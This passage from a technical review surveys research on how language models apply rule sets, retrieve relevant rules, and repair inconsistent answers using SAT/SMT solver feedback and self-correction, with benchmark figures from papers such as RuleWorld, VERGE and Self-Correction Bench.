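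Other collections are harder. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 problems on taxes, baggage, immigration and housing law. Its hardest subsets remain difficult for leading models, and more reasoning effort doesn't consistently help. *CL-bench* (2026) uses tasks that a model can solve only with new material supplied in the prompt. None of ten leading models solved more than 30% of them, and their errors included ignoring the material and misusing it.

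Missing information explains few of the failures on CL-bench. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) classified about 17,500 requirements from the benchmark's tasks and traced 95.5% of them to something in the prompt, most often an explicit statement. Twelve existing methods for making better use of the material gave only limited gains over putting all of it into the prompt.

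A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the rules properly. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the justifications that six models gave for rule-based decisions. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions that could be assessed had incomplete grounds. Some of these models may have considered a condition without mentioning it, but someone checking the answer can't tell whether they did.

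One newer experiment does compare a prompt with a solver, but on rules instead of earlier answers. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B solved 38% of RuleArena's baggage problems with the rules in the prompt, and all of them when it only extracted the facts and a solver applied the rules. However, the prompted replies averaged about 63 tokens, which leaves little room to work through the problems.

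### Rules the retriever misses

RuleArena has only 95 rules, and those for one area fit into a prompt. A large organisation may have thousands, so a program has to choose which ones to include. It usually picks the texts most similar to the question. This works well for facts, because a question about Georgia's capital and a sentence about it share most of their words. But a rule is more general than the cases it covers, so it may share few words with a question it applies to.

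Kassner and colleagues give an example of a retrieval problem, though they don't discuss it as one. A model answered that oxygen is colourless and that plants produce oxygen, but then that the gas plants produce is green. The last question doesn't mention oxygen. A search of the stored answers may find that plants produce oxygen, but only then can it look for the colour of oxygen.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RuleWorld to measure this. Its rules are deliberately odd, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. Suppose one rule is that happy people go to the forest and another is that anyone who enters the forest catches fire. Answering a question about what happens to Tom, who is happy, requires both rules, but only the first has anything in common with the question.

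Yu and colleagues tested three standard retrievers on rules in ordinary language. With 1,000 rules in the store, the best found 44% of the needed rules when it could return only as many as the question required. With 10,000 rules, it found 37%. Returning 100 rules raised the best results to 76% and 59%. If a question needs four rules and the retriever finds each with 76% probability, independently of the others, it finds all four only a third of the time.

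Yu and colleagues let a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, search the store of 10,000 rules in up to four rounds, using what it had worked out so far. It answered about 20% of the questions correctly, hardly more than with a single search. Their own method trains the model to choose rules internally at each step of its reasoning, which requires access to the model's internals. It found 88% of the needed rules but answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

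#### Searching by structure instead of wording

A program can also label each rule with structured fields and search those fields. *RIMRULE* (2026), a system for models that use software tools, first removes rules about tools that are not available for the task. It then compares the remaining rules with the question using a fixed vocabulary, so differences in phrasing matter less. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) instead put a whole library of rules into the prompt and left the model to find the right ones. Even GPT-4 had trouble doing this when the library was large and unstructured, so the paper proposed sorting the rules into a labelled hierarchy.

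*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) lets the model look up passages of a statute whenever it needs them. This improved the best results on hard problems from DeonticBench, but weaker models often did worse on numerical problems while using far more tokens. A weak model may fail at deciding what to look up.

#### Retrieving worked corrections

A store can also contain examples of corrected mistakes. *ConstraintLLM* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a store for a model that writes programs for a solver, for instance to schedule a factory's work. Each entry has a problem, a faulty program, an explanation of the fault and the repaired program. If the solver rejects the model's program, the system searches for entries with similar errors and picks the one whose problem has the types of constraint most similar to those in the current problem.

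It measures this similarity as the number of constraint types that two problems share, divided by the number that occur in either. A nurses' rota and a factory schedule may share few words, but both may need a constraint that no two items have the same value and another that limits how much of a resource is in use at once. If one problem has four types and the other has only two of those four, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5.

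Shi and colleagues illustrate the repair with the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through every city. The retrieved correction comes from a problem in which a buyer may skip cities. It replaced a constraint that forces a visit to every city with one that allows some to be skipped. The travelling salesman problem requires the opposite change, so the example helps only if the model applies the reason behind the correction. Copying the correction would leave the model's error in place.

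On 140 industrial problems, DeepSeek-V3 solved 38.5% with one fixed example in the prompt and 51.0% with four examples retrieved by similarity of wording. It solved 57.8% with four examples retrieved by constraint type and up to four rounds of correction. Because the correction rounds may account for part of that last gain, it doesn't show how much retrieving by constraint type helps. A test on logic puzzles without correction rounds better isolates the effect of the examples. There, 89% of puzzles were solved with four examples chosen by constraint type, against 32% with four fixed examples.

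### Long rule lists

Because retrievers miss rules, an alternative is to put the whole store into the prompt. Yu and colleagues did this with 1,000 rules in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 answered 80% of the questions that needed a single rule but only 47% of those that needed a chain of rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 83% and 64%, respectively.

They also measured how much of the difficulty comes from irrelevant rules. Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 averaged roughly 46% to 67% accuracy across the question types with 1,000 rules in the prompt, and 74% to 90% with only the rules each question needed. Irrelevant rules therefore account for a large part of the errors, but even with perfect retrieval the models would still get about one in ten to one in four answers wrong.

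An imperfect retriever may do no better than putting every rule in the prompt. With a store of 1,000 rules, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained all the rules and 29% when it contained only those chosen by the best of three retrievers. The shorter prompt was easier to read but lacked some of the needed rules.

Another option is to check one rule at a time. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models apply a content policy given in the prompt, including exceptions and conditions. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 54.2%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model designed for content moderation, scored 23.6% with the whole policy and 52.4% when it judged each rule separately. The strongest general models improved less with separate checks. A weaker model needs one call per rule to get the improvement, and a program still has to combine the verdicts when one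 rule is an exception to another.

Too many examples in a prompt can also lower accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' test on logic puzzles, the share of puzzles solved rose with each retrieved example up to the fourth, then fell from 89% to 70% with the fifth. The paper doesn't explain the fall. The fifth example is by design the least similar, so it may have led the model to follow a pattern that didn't fit.

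### Stating the constraints before solving

Some constraints are already in the question, and a model may forget them by the time it reaches an answer. A competition problem may ask for the remainder when a number is divided by 1,000, for example, and the model finds the number but omits the division. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-First Reasoning*, address this with two prompts:

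1. The model lists the constraints on the answer without solving the problem and summarises what they imply. If the answer must be divisible by 3 and lie between 100 and 200, the summary may state that it is a multiple of 3 from 102 to 198.
2. The model receives the problem again with this summary. It solves the problem step by step and checks each major result against the summary.

A simple program searches the problem for words that suggest such constraints and skips the first prompt if it finds none. On four sets of competition problems, average accuracy rose by 2.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most, from 70.8% to 79.2%. Ma and colleagues found that in most of the problems Qwen3.5-9B newly got right, the model had previously reached a plausible result but failed to put it into the required form. Few of the fixes involved a new way of solving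 the problem.

Much of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. On three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 85.0% without the method and 93.3% with it, but the method used about 1.7 times as many tokens. When Ma and colleagues had the model reason for longer without the method, using slightly fewer tokens than the method did, it averaged 90.9%.

The remaining advantage of 2.4 points is hard to separate from chance. The program that looks for constraints sent 83 of the 90 AIME problems through both prompts. Sending all 90 through should have given nearly the same result, but the average was 89.6%, lower than for longer reasoning alone. On OlympiadBench, where answers take many forms, the method raised accuracy only from 90.7% to 91.1%.

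The first prompt can also introduce errors. If the summary wrongly requires an even number, for example, the model may find the correct odd answer and then discard it for breaking that constraint. Ma and colleagues checked the listed constraints against the problems by hand and found that each of the four models had invented between 14% and 18% of the constraints it listed. Among the constraints that reached the second prompt, 97.5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were valid, but only 73.9% of those from the smallest model, which also gained least from the method.

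## Regenerating an answer from a solver's report of the conflict

A MaxSAT solver chooses between conflicting answers using only confidence scores. In regeneration, the model receives the solver's report of the conflict and can reread the source to work out which answer was wrong.

### The repair loop

Salla and colleagues designed their loop for a bundle of questions about one case file. It runs after every answer:

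1. The model labels the statement in the question as entailed, contradicted or unknown, and the program adds the extracted commitment to a record that already holds the case file and the commitments from earlier answers.
2. A solver checks whether the record is still satisfiable. If it is, the answer stands.
3. If not, the solver returns an unsat core of conflicting commitments.
4. The model receives the case file, the question and the core, and proposes a repair.
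5. The solver checks the record with the repair in place, and the system accepts the repair only if the record is satisfiable.
6. After two failed attempts, the system drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

The model can change its latest label, withdraw earlier answers, or keep the label and weaken the commitment, for instance by dropping a detail that the extractor inferred. Weakening changes only the record, so the user sees the same answer. If several repairs work, the system prefers the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers, then one that keeps the latest label, then the one with the simplest formula.

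#### A meeting room with a capacity limit

One of their examples involves two meetings and a room with limited capacity. To add numbers, suppose Room 1 holds ten people. Meeting A has six people and meeting B has seven. Both take place in Room 1, but the case file doesn't give the times.

| Statement in the question | Model's label | Solver's check |
|---|---|---|
| A and B overlap | Entailed | Satisfiable, because nothing in the record requires the room to stay within its limit |
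| Room 1 stays within its limit | Entailed | Unsatisfiable, because an overlap puts 13 people in a room for ten |

The core contains both commitments. In Salla and colleagues' account, the system then changes the answer about the overlap to "unknown", and the record is satisfiable again.

Their own preference rule would lead to the opposite repair, keeping the answer about the overlap and changing the one about the limit. The record was satisfiable before the latest commitment, so dropping that commitment always restores satisfiability without withdrawing any earlier answer. The rule therefore keeps the earlier answer whether or not it was right. Here the case file supports neither statement, so both labels should have been "unknown", and either repair leaves one mistake in place.

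If the case file also required every booking to respect the limit, the solver would have rejected the first answer immediately.

### Results on the multi-query benchmark

The 390 case files cover four domains: 120 have relational puzzles, 100 have constraints on times and capacities, 80 have policies and rules, and 90 deliberately leave out information. Salla and colleagues set aside a tenth of the files (39 files, with about 245 bundles) for testing. They ran the main methods on five open models. The table gives the set consistency rate, with accuracy in brackets.

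| Model | Direct answers | Vote over 20 samples | Checking only | Checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 (0.80) | 0.63 (0.86) | 0.88 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.85) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.52 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.85 (0.80) | 0.92 (0.83) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 (0.79) | 0.62 (0.84) | 0.86 (0.80) | 0.92 (0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 (0.76) | 0.57 (0.82) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.90 (0.81) |
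| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.46 (0.74) | 0.53 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.76) | 0.88 (0.79) |

Accuracy changed much less than consistency. With repair, accuracy was one point lower than with voting for every model, and one point higher than with step-by-step prompting alone.

Because the set consistency rate is all-or-nothing, Salla and colleagues also report revision cost, the average number of commitments that must change to make a bundle satisfiable. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 1.9 to 0.3.

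A further test added the system's parts one at a time. The figures are averages over the five models, and running time is relative to that of direct answers.

| Method | Set consistency rate | Accuracy | Revision cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.52 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| Checking, with "unknown" as the fallback | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 1.29 |
| Retrying without the core | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.6 | 1.42 |
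| Retrying with the core | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 1.51 |

Checking accounted for 32 of the 39 points gained, retrying for four, and showing the model the core for three. Three points is about seven bundles per model, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the benefit of the core is uncertain in this experiment. Allowing one repair attempt instead of two gave 0.89, and so did preventing the system from withdrawing earlier answers.

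The full loop took 1.44 to 1.58 times as long as direct answers, depending on the model, while voting took 2.55 to 2.75 times as long. These are elapsed times, and voting probably ran many of its twenty samples in parallel, since twenty samples require roughly twenty times as much generated text. The difference in total computation is therefore likely to be larger.

Set consistency after repair ranged from 0.88 on the files with missing information to 0.93 on those about times and capacities. Salla and colleagues conclude that repair helps most where constraints are tight, but they don't report consistency by domain before repair, so their results can't show this.

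#### Problems with the scores

The extractor and solver that guide the repair also produce the score. The system revises commitments until the solver accepts them, and the set consistency rate measures how often the solver accepts them, so a large rise is almost guaranteed. If the extractor misreads an answer, the mistake affects both the repair and the score. Accuracy is a more independent measure because it compares the answers with labels from human annotators.

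The results for checking alone are also hard to reconcile with the description of the method. An answer of "unknown" adds no commitment, so changing every conflicting answer to "unknown" should make every bundle satisfiable and give a rate of 1.00, but the reported rates are 0.80 to 0.88. Salla and colleagues say they give up on a bundle when a repair would withdraw more than three earlier answers, but dropping the latest commitment would avoid that.

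They also argue that the gains don't come from answering "unknown" more often, because the share of such answers hardly changed. In a lighter test with DeepSeek-R1, checking alone raised the set consistency rate from 0.62 to 0.92. If it did so by substituting "unknown", it changed at least one answer in 30% of the bundles, which is at least 6% of all answers at about five questions per bundle. Yet the reported share of "unknown" rose only from 18% to 19%. Elsewhere the paper attributes the improvement on files with missing information mainly to replacing overconfident answers with "unknown". That is often the correct label for those files, but it still means giving up a definite answer.

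The lighter test also had different baselines. DeepSeek-R1's direct answers had an accuracy of 0.68 in the lighter test and 0.80 in the main test, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both tests show a large rise in consistency, but its exact size is uncertain.

Salla and colleagues describe another baseline that puts earlier questions and answers into the prompt. It would have let them compare regeneration with retrieval on the same bundles, but they report no results for it.

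### How much the report should tell the model

The core may have added little because each question had only three possible labels, so rejecting one left only two to try. More detailed answers can be wrong in many more ways.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested regeneration from a solver's report with 65 questions about a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first translated 64 safety requirements into formulas. Each question described a state of the machine and asked what the machine must do. To check an answer, a solver looks for a situation that fits the requirements and the described state but not the answer. If it finds one, the answer doesn't follow from the requirements, and the situation is a counterexample.

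Suppose an alarm must sound if the machine is delivering a bolus (a single large dose of fluid) and has infused more than 400 mL. The model answers that no alarm is needed at 450 mL. The solver returns a situation that meets every requirement and in which the alarm is on.

Hall and Eiers allowed up to five retries and varied only what the model learned after a rejection.

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers accepted in the end |
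|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

Telling the model only that its answer was rejected barely helped, while the full report led to an accepted answer on all but one question. In a case like the alarm, though, the counterexample contains the correct setting, so the model can copy it without understanding the mistake. The verifier that guided the repair again scored the answers, so the experiment shows that detailed feedback helps a model satisfy a set of formulas, but it does not show that the formulas are right.

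It may also matter whether the model edits its old answer or starts again. *VerifiAgent* (2025), which describes a system that checks a model's reasoning, reports better results when the model used the system's feedback to write a new solution than when it revised the incorrect one.

### VERGE and longer answers

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to free-text answers with many claims. In each of up to three rounds, the model writes an answer and splits it into claims. It translates each logical, mathematical or temporal claim into a formula three times, and the system uses the result only if a solver proves that at least two of the translations are equivalent. The solver then labels the claim as entailed by the context, possible or contradictory. A panel of language-model judges assesses claims that are vague or depend on common sense.

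A final check tests all the claims together. Claims from the judges' side become true-or-false variables, and the model adds rules that connect them to the formulas, such as a rule that a "small" number is below ten.

In one example, every guest at a party drinks wine or beer, wine drinkers eat cheese, and nobody who eats cheese likes fish. Alan is a guest and likes fish. The model first answers that he drinks wine. The solver finds that he would then eat cheese and so could not like fish, and its report includes an instruction to remove the claim about wine. In the second round, the model answers that Alan drinks beer, which the solver confirms.

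#### Suggesting which claims to change

An unsat core lists claims that conflict, but VERGE also suggests which of them to give up. It computes a minimal correction subset, a group of claims whose removal restores consistency, where adding any one of them back would break it again. The program goes through the claims in descending order of confidence, keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept, and puts the rest in the subset. This takes 30 solver calls for 30 claims, but a false claim with high confidence can cause several true ones to be rejected, as in MaxSAT selection. The model then rewrites the answer and may find a better solution than deleting the rejected claims.

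The table gives the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B with different kinds of feedback. FOLIO and ProofWriter test whether a conclusion follows from premises, ZebraLogic and AR-LSAT consist of logic puzzles, and BBEH and HLE are difficult tests on many subjects.

| Test | Step-by-step reasoning, no repair | Judges only, no solver | "Unsatisfiable" only | Core | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
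| ProofWriter | 52.4 | 75.8 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 89.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 84.0 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 87.8 | 84.6 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| BBEH | 38.4 | 41.7 | 40.1 | 42.7 | 58.9 |
| HLE | 14.2 | 13.2 | 19.8 | 23.2 | 30.5 |

These scores measure the final answers against reference answers, so they avoid the circularity in the other two experiments. Accuracy averaged 63% when the model was told only that its claims were unsatisfiable, 67% with the core and 74% with the full report. More specific feedback improved accuracy on every test, though barely on AR-LSAT.

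The comparison with unaided reasoning is less convincing. FOLIO has three possible labels, so the unaided score of 32.0% is no better than guessing, which suggests a problem with the baseline. The version without a solver reached 80.8% on the same test, so the solver can't explain most of the gain over that baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 70.4% on FOLIO by itself, served as all the judges regardless of which model wrote the answers. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, produced valid formulas only about 30% of the time, yet VERGE scored 89.2% on FOLIO with it, more than with the larger model. Much of the improvement may come from the judges and the extra attempts.

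#### Accepting an answer

VERGE scores each claim 1 if the context entails it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if it is only possible and 0 if it is contradicted. The answer's score is the average of these scores, reduced when they vary widely. VERGE accepts an answer if it scores at least 0.75 and its claims are jointly satisfiable.

An answer containing only possible claims scores 0.7, so it can't pass even if it is correct. This matters for questions about what could happen. In a scheduling example, the correct answer contains three possible claims and two entailed ones. The published formula would give it a failing score of about 0.67, but the worked example gives each possible claim 0.95 and the whole answer 0.965.

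If no answer passes within three rounds, VERGE returns the one with the highest score. A user can therefore receive an answer that the solver found inconsistent, whereas Salla and colleagues' loop would return "unknown". Each round takes 15 to 30 seconds for answers with more than 20 claims, compared with about two seconds for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Oh and colleagues run the solver before the model for tasks such as writing a sample message that breaks a moderation policy without being violent. The solver finds a consistent set of truth values for the policy's clauses, and the model writes a message to match. A language model then checks the message against each clause, and any mismatch prompts a revision. If the revisions fail, the solver rules out that set of values and finds another.

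### When the formula is wrong

A solver can report a conflict even when no answer is wrong. Suppose meeting B has four people instead of seven. Both meetings then fit into Room 1 at once, so the two answers are compatible. But if the translation turns "holds ten people" into "fewer than ten people", the solver still reports a conflict, and the model may withdraw a correct answer. The translation should be corrected to "at most ten people" and the answers left unchanged.

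VERGE lets the model revise a doubtful formula, but only by making it stricter, and this one needs to be looser.

#### Repairing the translation

In *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026), the model repairs formulas instead of answers. The model translates a problem, such as a staff roster, into constraints, and a solver looks for a solution. If there is none, either the problem is impossible or the translation is too strict. The system finds a minimal conflict set among the model's constraints and presents both possibilities to the model. The model can correct a constraint that misstates the problem, or leave them all unchanged, in which case the system reports that no solution exists.

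For a roster of six workers over five days, the conflict set contained the staffing requirement for the last day and one limit on each worker's shifts, seven constraints in total. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than it was in the text. It identified this error and relaxed the constraint, and the solver then found a valid roster.

In a second example, four regions that all border one another must be coloured with only three colours so that no neighbours match, which is impossible. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that there was no solution, it weakened the rule about neighbours and returned a map with two neighbours in the same colour. When it was told that this rule was the conflict, it correctly identified the rule as faithful to the problem and left it unchanged.

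On 14 impossible problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 invented a solution 11 times when given only the solver's error message and once when given the conflict set. It invented none without a solver, so the loop with only the error message was worse than no loop. *Sage* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into a formal language, addresses a similar problem, in which models that receive only compiler errors often delete or trivialise assumptions to make a statement compile.

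The stronger of Sarkar's two models, Gemma 4 31B, didn't invent solutions in any version with a solver. The table shows its accuracy on all 77 problems.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no solver | 98.7% |
| Solver, no repair | 84.4% |
| Solver, repair from the bare error message | 88.3% |
| Solver, repair from the conflict set | 89.6% |

The last two results differ by a single problem. Every failure without repair was in staff scheduling, where the constraints involve counting workers and shifts, and the conflict sets led to correct results on only a third of those problems. Step-by-step reasoning was more accurate overall, but the solver can prove that a solution is optimal or that none exists, provided the translation is right.

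Sarkar presents minimal conflict sets as a new form of feedback for repairing translations, but the basic idea appeared earlier in *VERUS-LM* (2025), where the model revises its translation using an explanation of why the formulas are unsatisfiable. *VERUS-LM* treats every such conflict as a sign of a translation error, which would be a mistake if the source contradicts itself.

#### Checking the translation independently

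All of these repairs start from a conflict, so they miss translations that are too loose. If the model leaves out the room's limit, the solver reports no conflict. A separate check of the formulas can catch some of these errors.

In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), a model writes concrete examples of each constraint, and a solver compares them with the formula. An example with exactly ten people in Room 1 would show that "fewer than ten" is wrong.

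Hall and Eiers translated each dialysis requirement five times and used a solver to check whether the translations were equivalent. They differed for 12 of the 64 requirements. One cause was a pair of rules for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL per minute, which made it unclear what rule applied at exactly 200. The model used the cases the solver found where the translations differed to rewrite the requirements until all five translations agreed. Agreement shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but that wording may not mean what the original writer intended.

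In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) compare each formula with the possible meanings of the original sentence, which they derive from a hand-built English grammar without using a language model. If a sentence is ambiguous, the system accepts a formula for any of its meanings. For example, "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different book.

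They also tested repair on 500 faulty formulas from three small models, with up to three attempts each. Asking the model to try again fixed 4.8% of the formulas, and giving it a short diagnosis of the error fixed 22.8%. Showing it the formulas for acceptable meanings fixed 62.6%, even though the model then had a correct formula to copy.

Clark and Katz used the grammar as a filter, passing a problem to the reasoning program only if every formula had been matched to an acceptable meaning. All the resulting answers were correct, but the system answered only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions, depending on the test.

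## Where regeneration fails: unreliable self-checks and forgotten commitments

In the repair loop described above, a solver outside the model checks whether an answer conflicts with the others. A solver needs formulas, so many systems have the model check its own answers instead, and these checks are often wrong. Even with a solver, the model can return an answer that contradicts earlier answers that were consistent with each other.

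### The model as its own checker

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built an early loop that detects and removes contradictions by prompting alone. A model writes a short encyclopedia entry, and the system processes each sentence in three steps:

1. A program picks out a fact, such as a person's date of birth, and leaves the date blank. The model writes a new sentence that fills the blank.
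2. A second prompt asks whether the old and new sentences contradict each other.
3. If they do, a third prompt has the model rewrite the old sentence without the conflicting detail.

ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born in the United States in 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. The rewrite removed both years and kept the country. Freeman was born in 1957, so keeping either sentence would have left an error. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false.

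The system repeats this for three rounds and then deletes any sentence it still flags. It removed 89.5% of ChatGPT's contradictions when ChatGPT was also the checker, but only 25.5% with a weaker checker, Vicuna-13B. Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the entry, and removal used 90 times as many. The system compares only two versions of the same sentence, so it would miss a conflict between different sentences, like the one in the sparrow answers.

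A model can remove a doubtful detail more easily than it can find the right one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

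Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When GPT-3.5 was tested this way, its score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. A loop that stops at the right answer can't replace it with a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question each rejection also eliminates an option. Other gains came from a poor first prompt. On one writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it.

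Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's checks of its own work with checks by a program that is always right. They used four kinds of puzzle: making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, planning how to stack blocks, and the same block puzzles with disguised names. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Methods that use a checker had up to 15 rounds.

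| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Same prompt again until the program accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocks | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised blocks | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, mainly because GPT-4 rejected good solutions. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Self-checking helped on the ordinary block puzzles, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans.

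The method in the last column uses no feedback but keeps most of the gain. Much of the benefit of a repair loop can therefore come from making extra attempts and having a reliable program choose among them. Naming the error made a large difference only on the ordinary block puzzles, so experiments on detailed conflict reports need to compare them with simply asking again.

### Self-correction in newer models

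The 2023 result no longer holds for every kind of task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had newer models revise their answers without outside feedback. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after revision on three of their tests. In the satisfiability problems, the model must find true-or-false values that make a formula true. BBEH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE expert-level questions.

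| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

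A model can check its answer to a satisfiability problem by substituting the values and looking for a part of the formula that fails. On these problems, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. HLE offers no such check, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers there from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with sampling several answers and voting, so extra computation may explain part of the gains.

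Checking a rota against a list of rules resembles the satisfiability task, because the model has a complete proposal to test. Deciding whether a set of answers can all be true is harder, because the model has to find a situation that fits them all or show that none exists. GPT-4o missed most of the conflicts among its own answers in the test by Song and colleagues.

On open-ended tasks, successful self-correction depends heavily on finding the fault. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten criteria. Over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the unmet criteria, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from about 19% to 98.4%. A large rise was likely because the same checklist determined the score, but the result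 shows that the models could make the corrections once they knew what was missing. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that reasoning models gained little from added self-correction methods, which took a lot of extra time.

#### Why accurate models have more to lose

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the answers that revision repairs from those it spoils. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

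change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Revision corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35.0%) but made 159 of its 2,921 correct answers wrong (5.4%), so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. At that starting accuracy and correction rate, revision helps only if it makes fewer than 4.2% of the correct answers wrong. With the same correction rate, a model that started at 60% could change up to 23% of its correct answers to wrong ones without losing accuracy.

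Zhang tested revision on 29 open-weight models, including some trained for reasoning. It lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. A system can instead try to predict from the first answer whether revision will help, and revise only if so. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. Zhang calls the selective results exploratory, and with some other models the predictor blocked useful revisions.

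Some apparent gains have little to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that in models of up to about 12 billion parameters, most of the change in score came from whether the scoring program could read the answer, so a second attempt in the right format counts as a correction. In Zhang's test, Llama 3.1 8B's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 17% to 43%. The low starting score suggests that formatting or missing working steps may have contributed.

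#### Whose error it appears to be

Whether a model corrects an error also depends on where the error appears in the conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training were, on average, 64.5% less likely to reach the correct answer when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the gap to training data that rarely shows a writer correcting a mistake.

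This suggests that a system should present an answer for checking as if someone else had written it. But the benefit may be small. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Results with planted errors are also mixed. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that a range of open-weight models often corrected errors planted in their reasoning, within a single response.

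Self-correction now works well where the check is mechanical, but elsewhere its average effect is small and can be negative. Nearly all these tests score questions separately, and none covers the strongest models released since mid-2026. It is still unclear how well those models can find contradictions among their own answers.

### A consistent record and an answer that breaks it

Suppose a scheduling assistant has agreed that Bob is not on Tuesday, and a program has stored this commitment in a record. Two different things can now go wrong:

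| | Record | Rota returned to the user | Record alone | Record and rota together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Bob is not on Tuesday" and "Bob is on Tuesday" | Any | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
| Drift | "Bob is not on Tuesday" | Bob is on Tuesday | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
| No error | "Bob is not on Tuesday" | Bob is on Wednesday | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |

In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) calls the middle case satisfiable drift. A solver that checks only the record reports no problem, even though the rota the user receives breaks the agreement.

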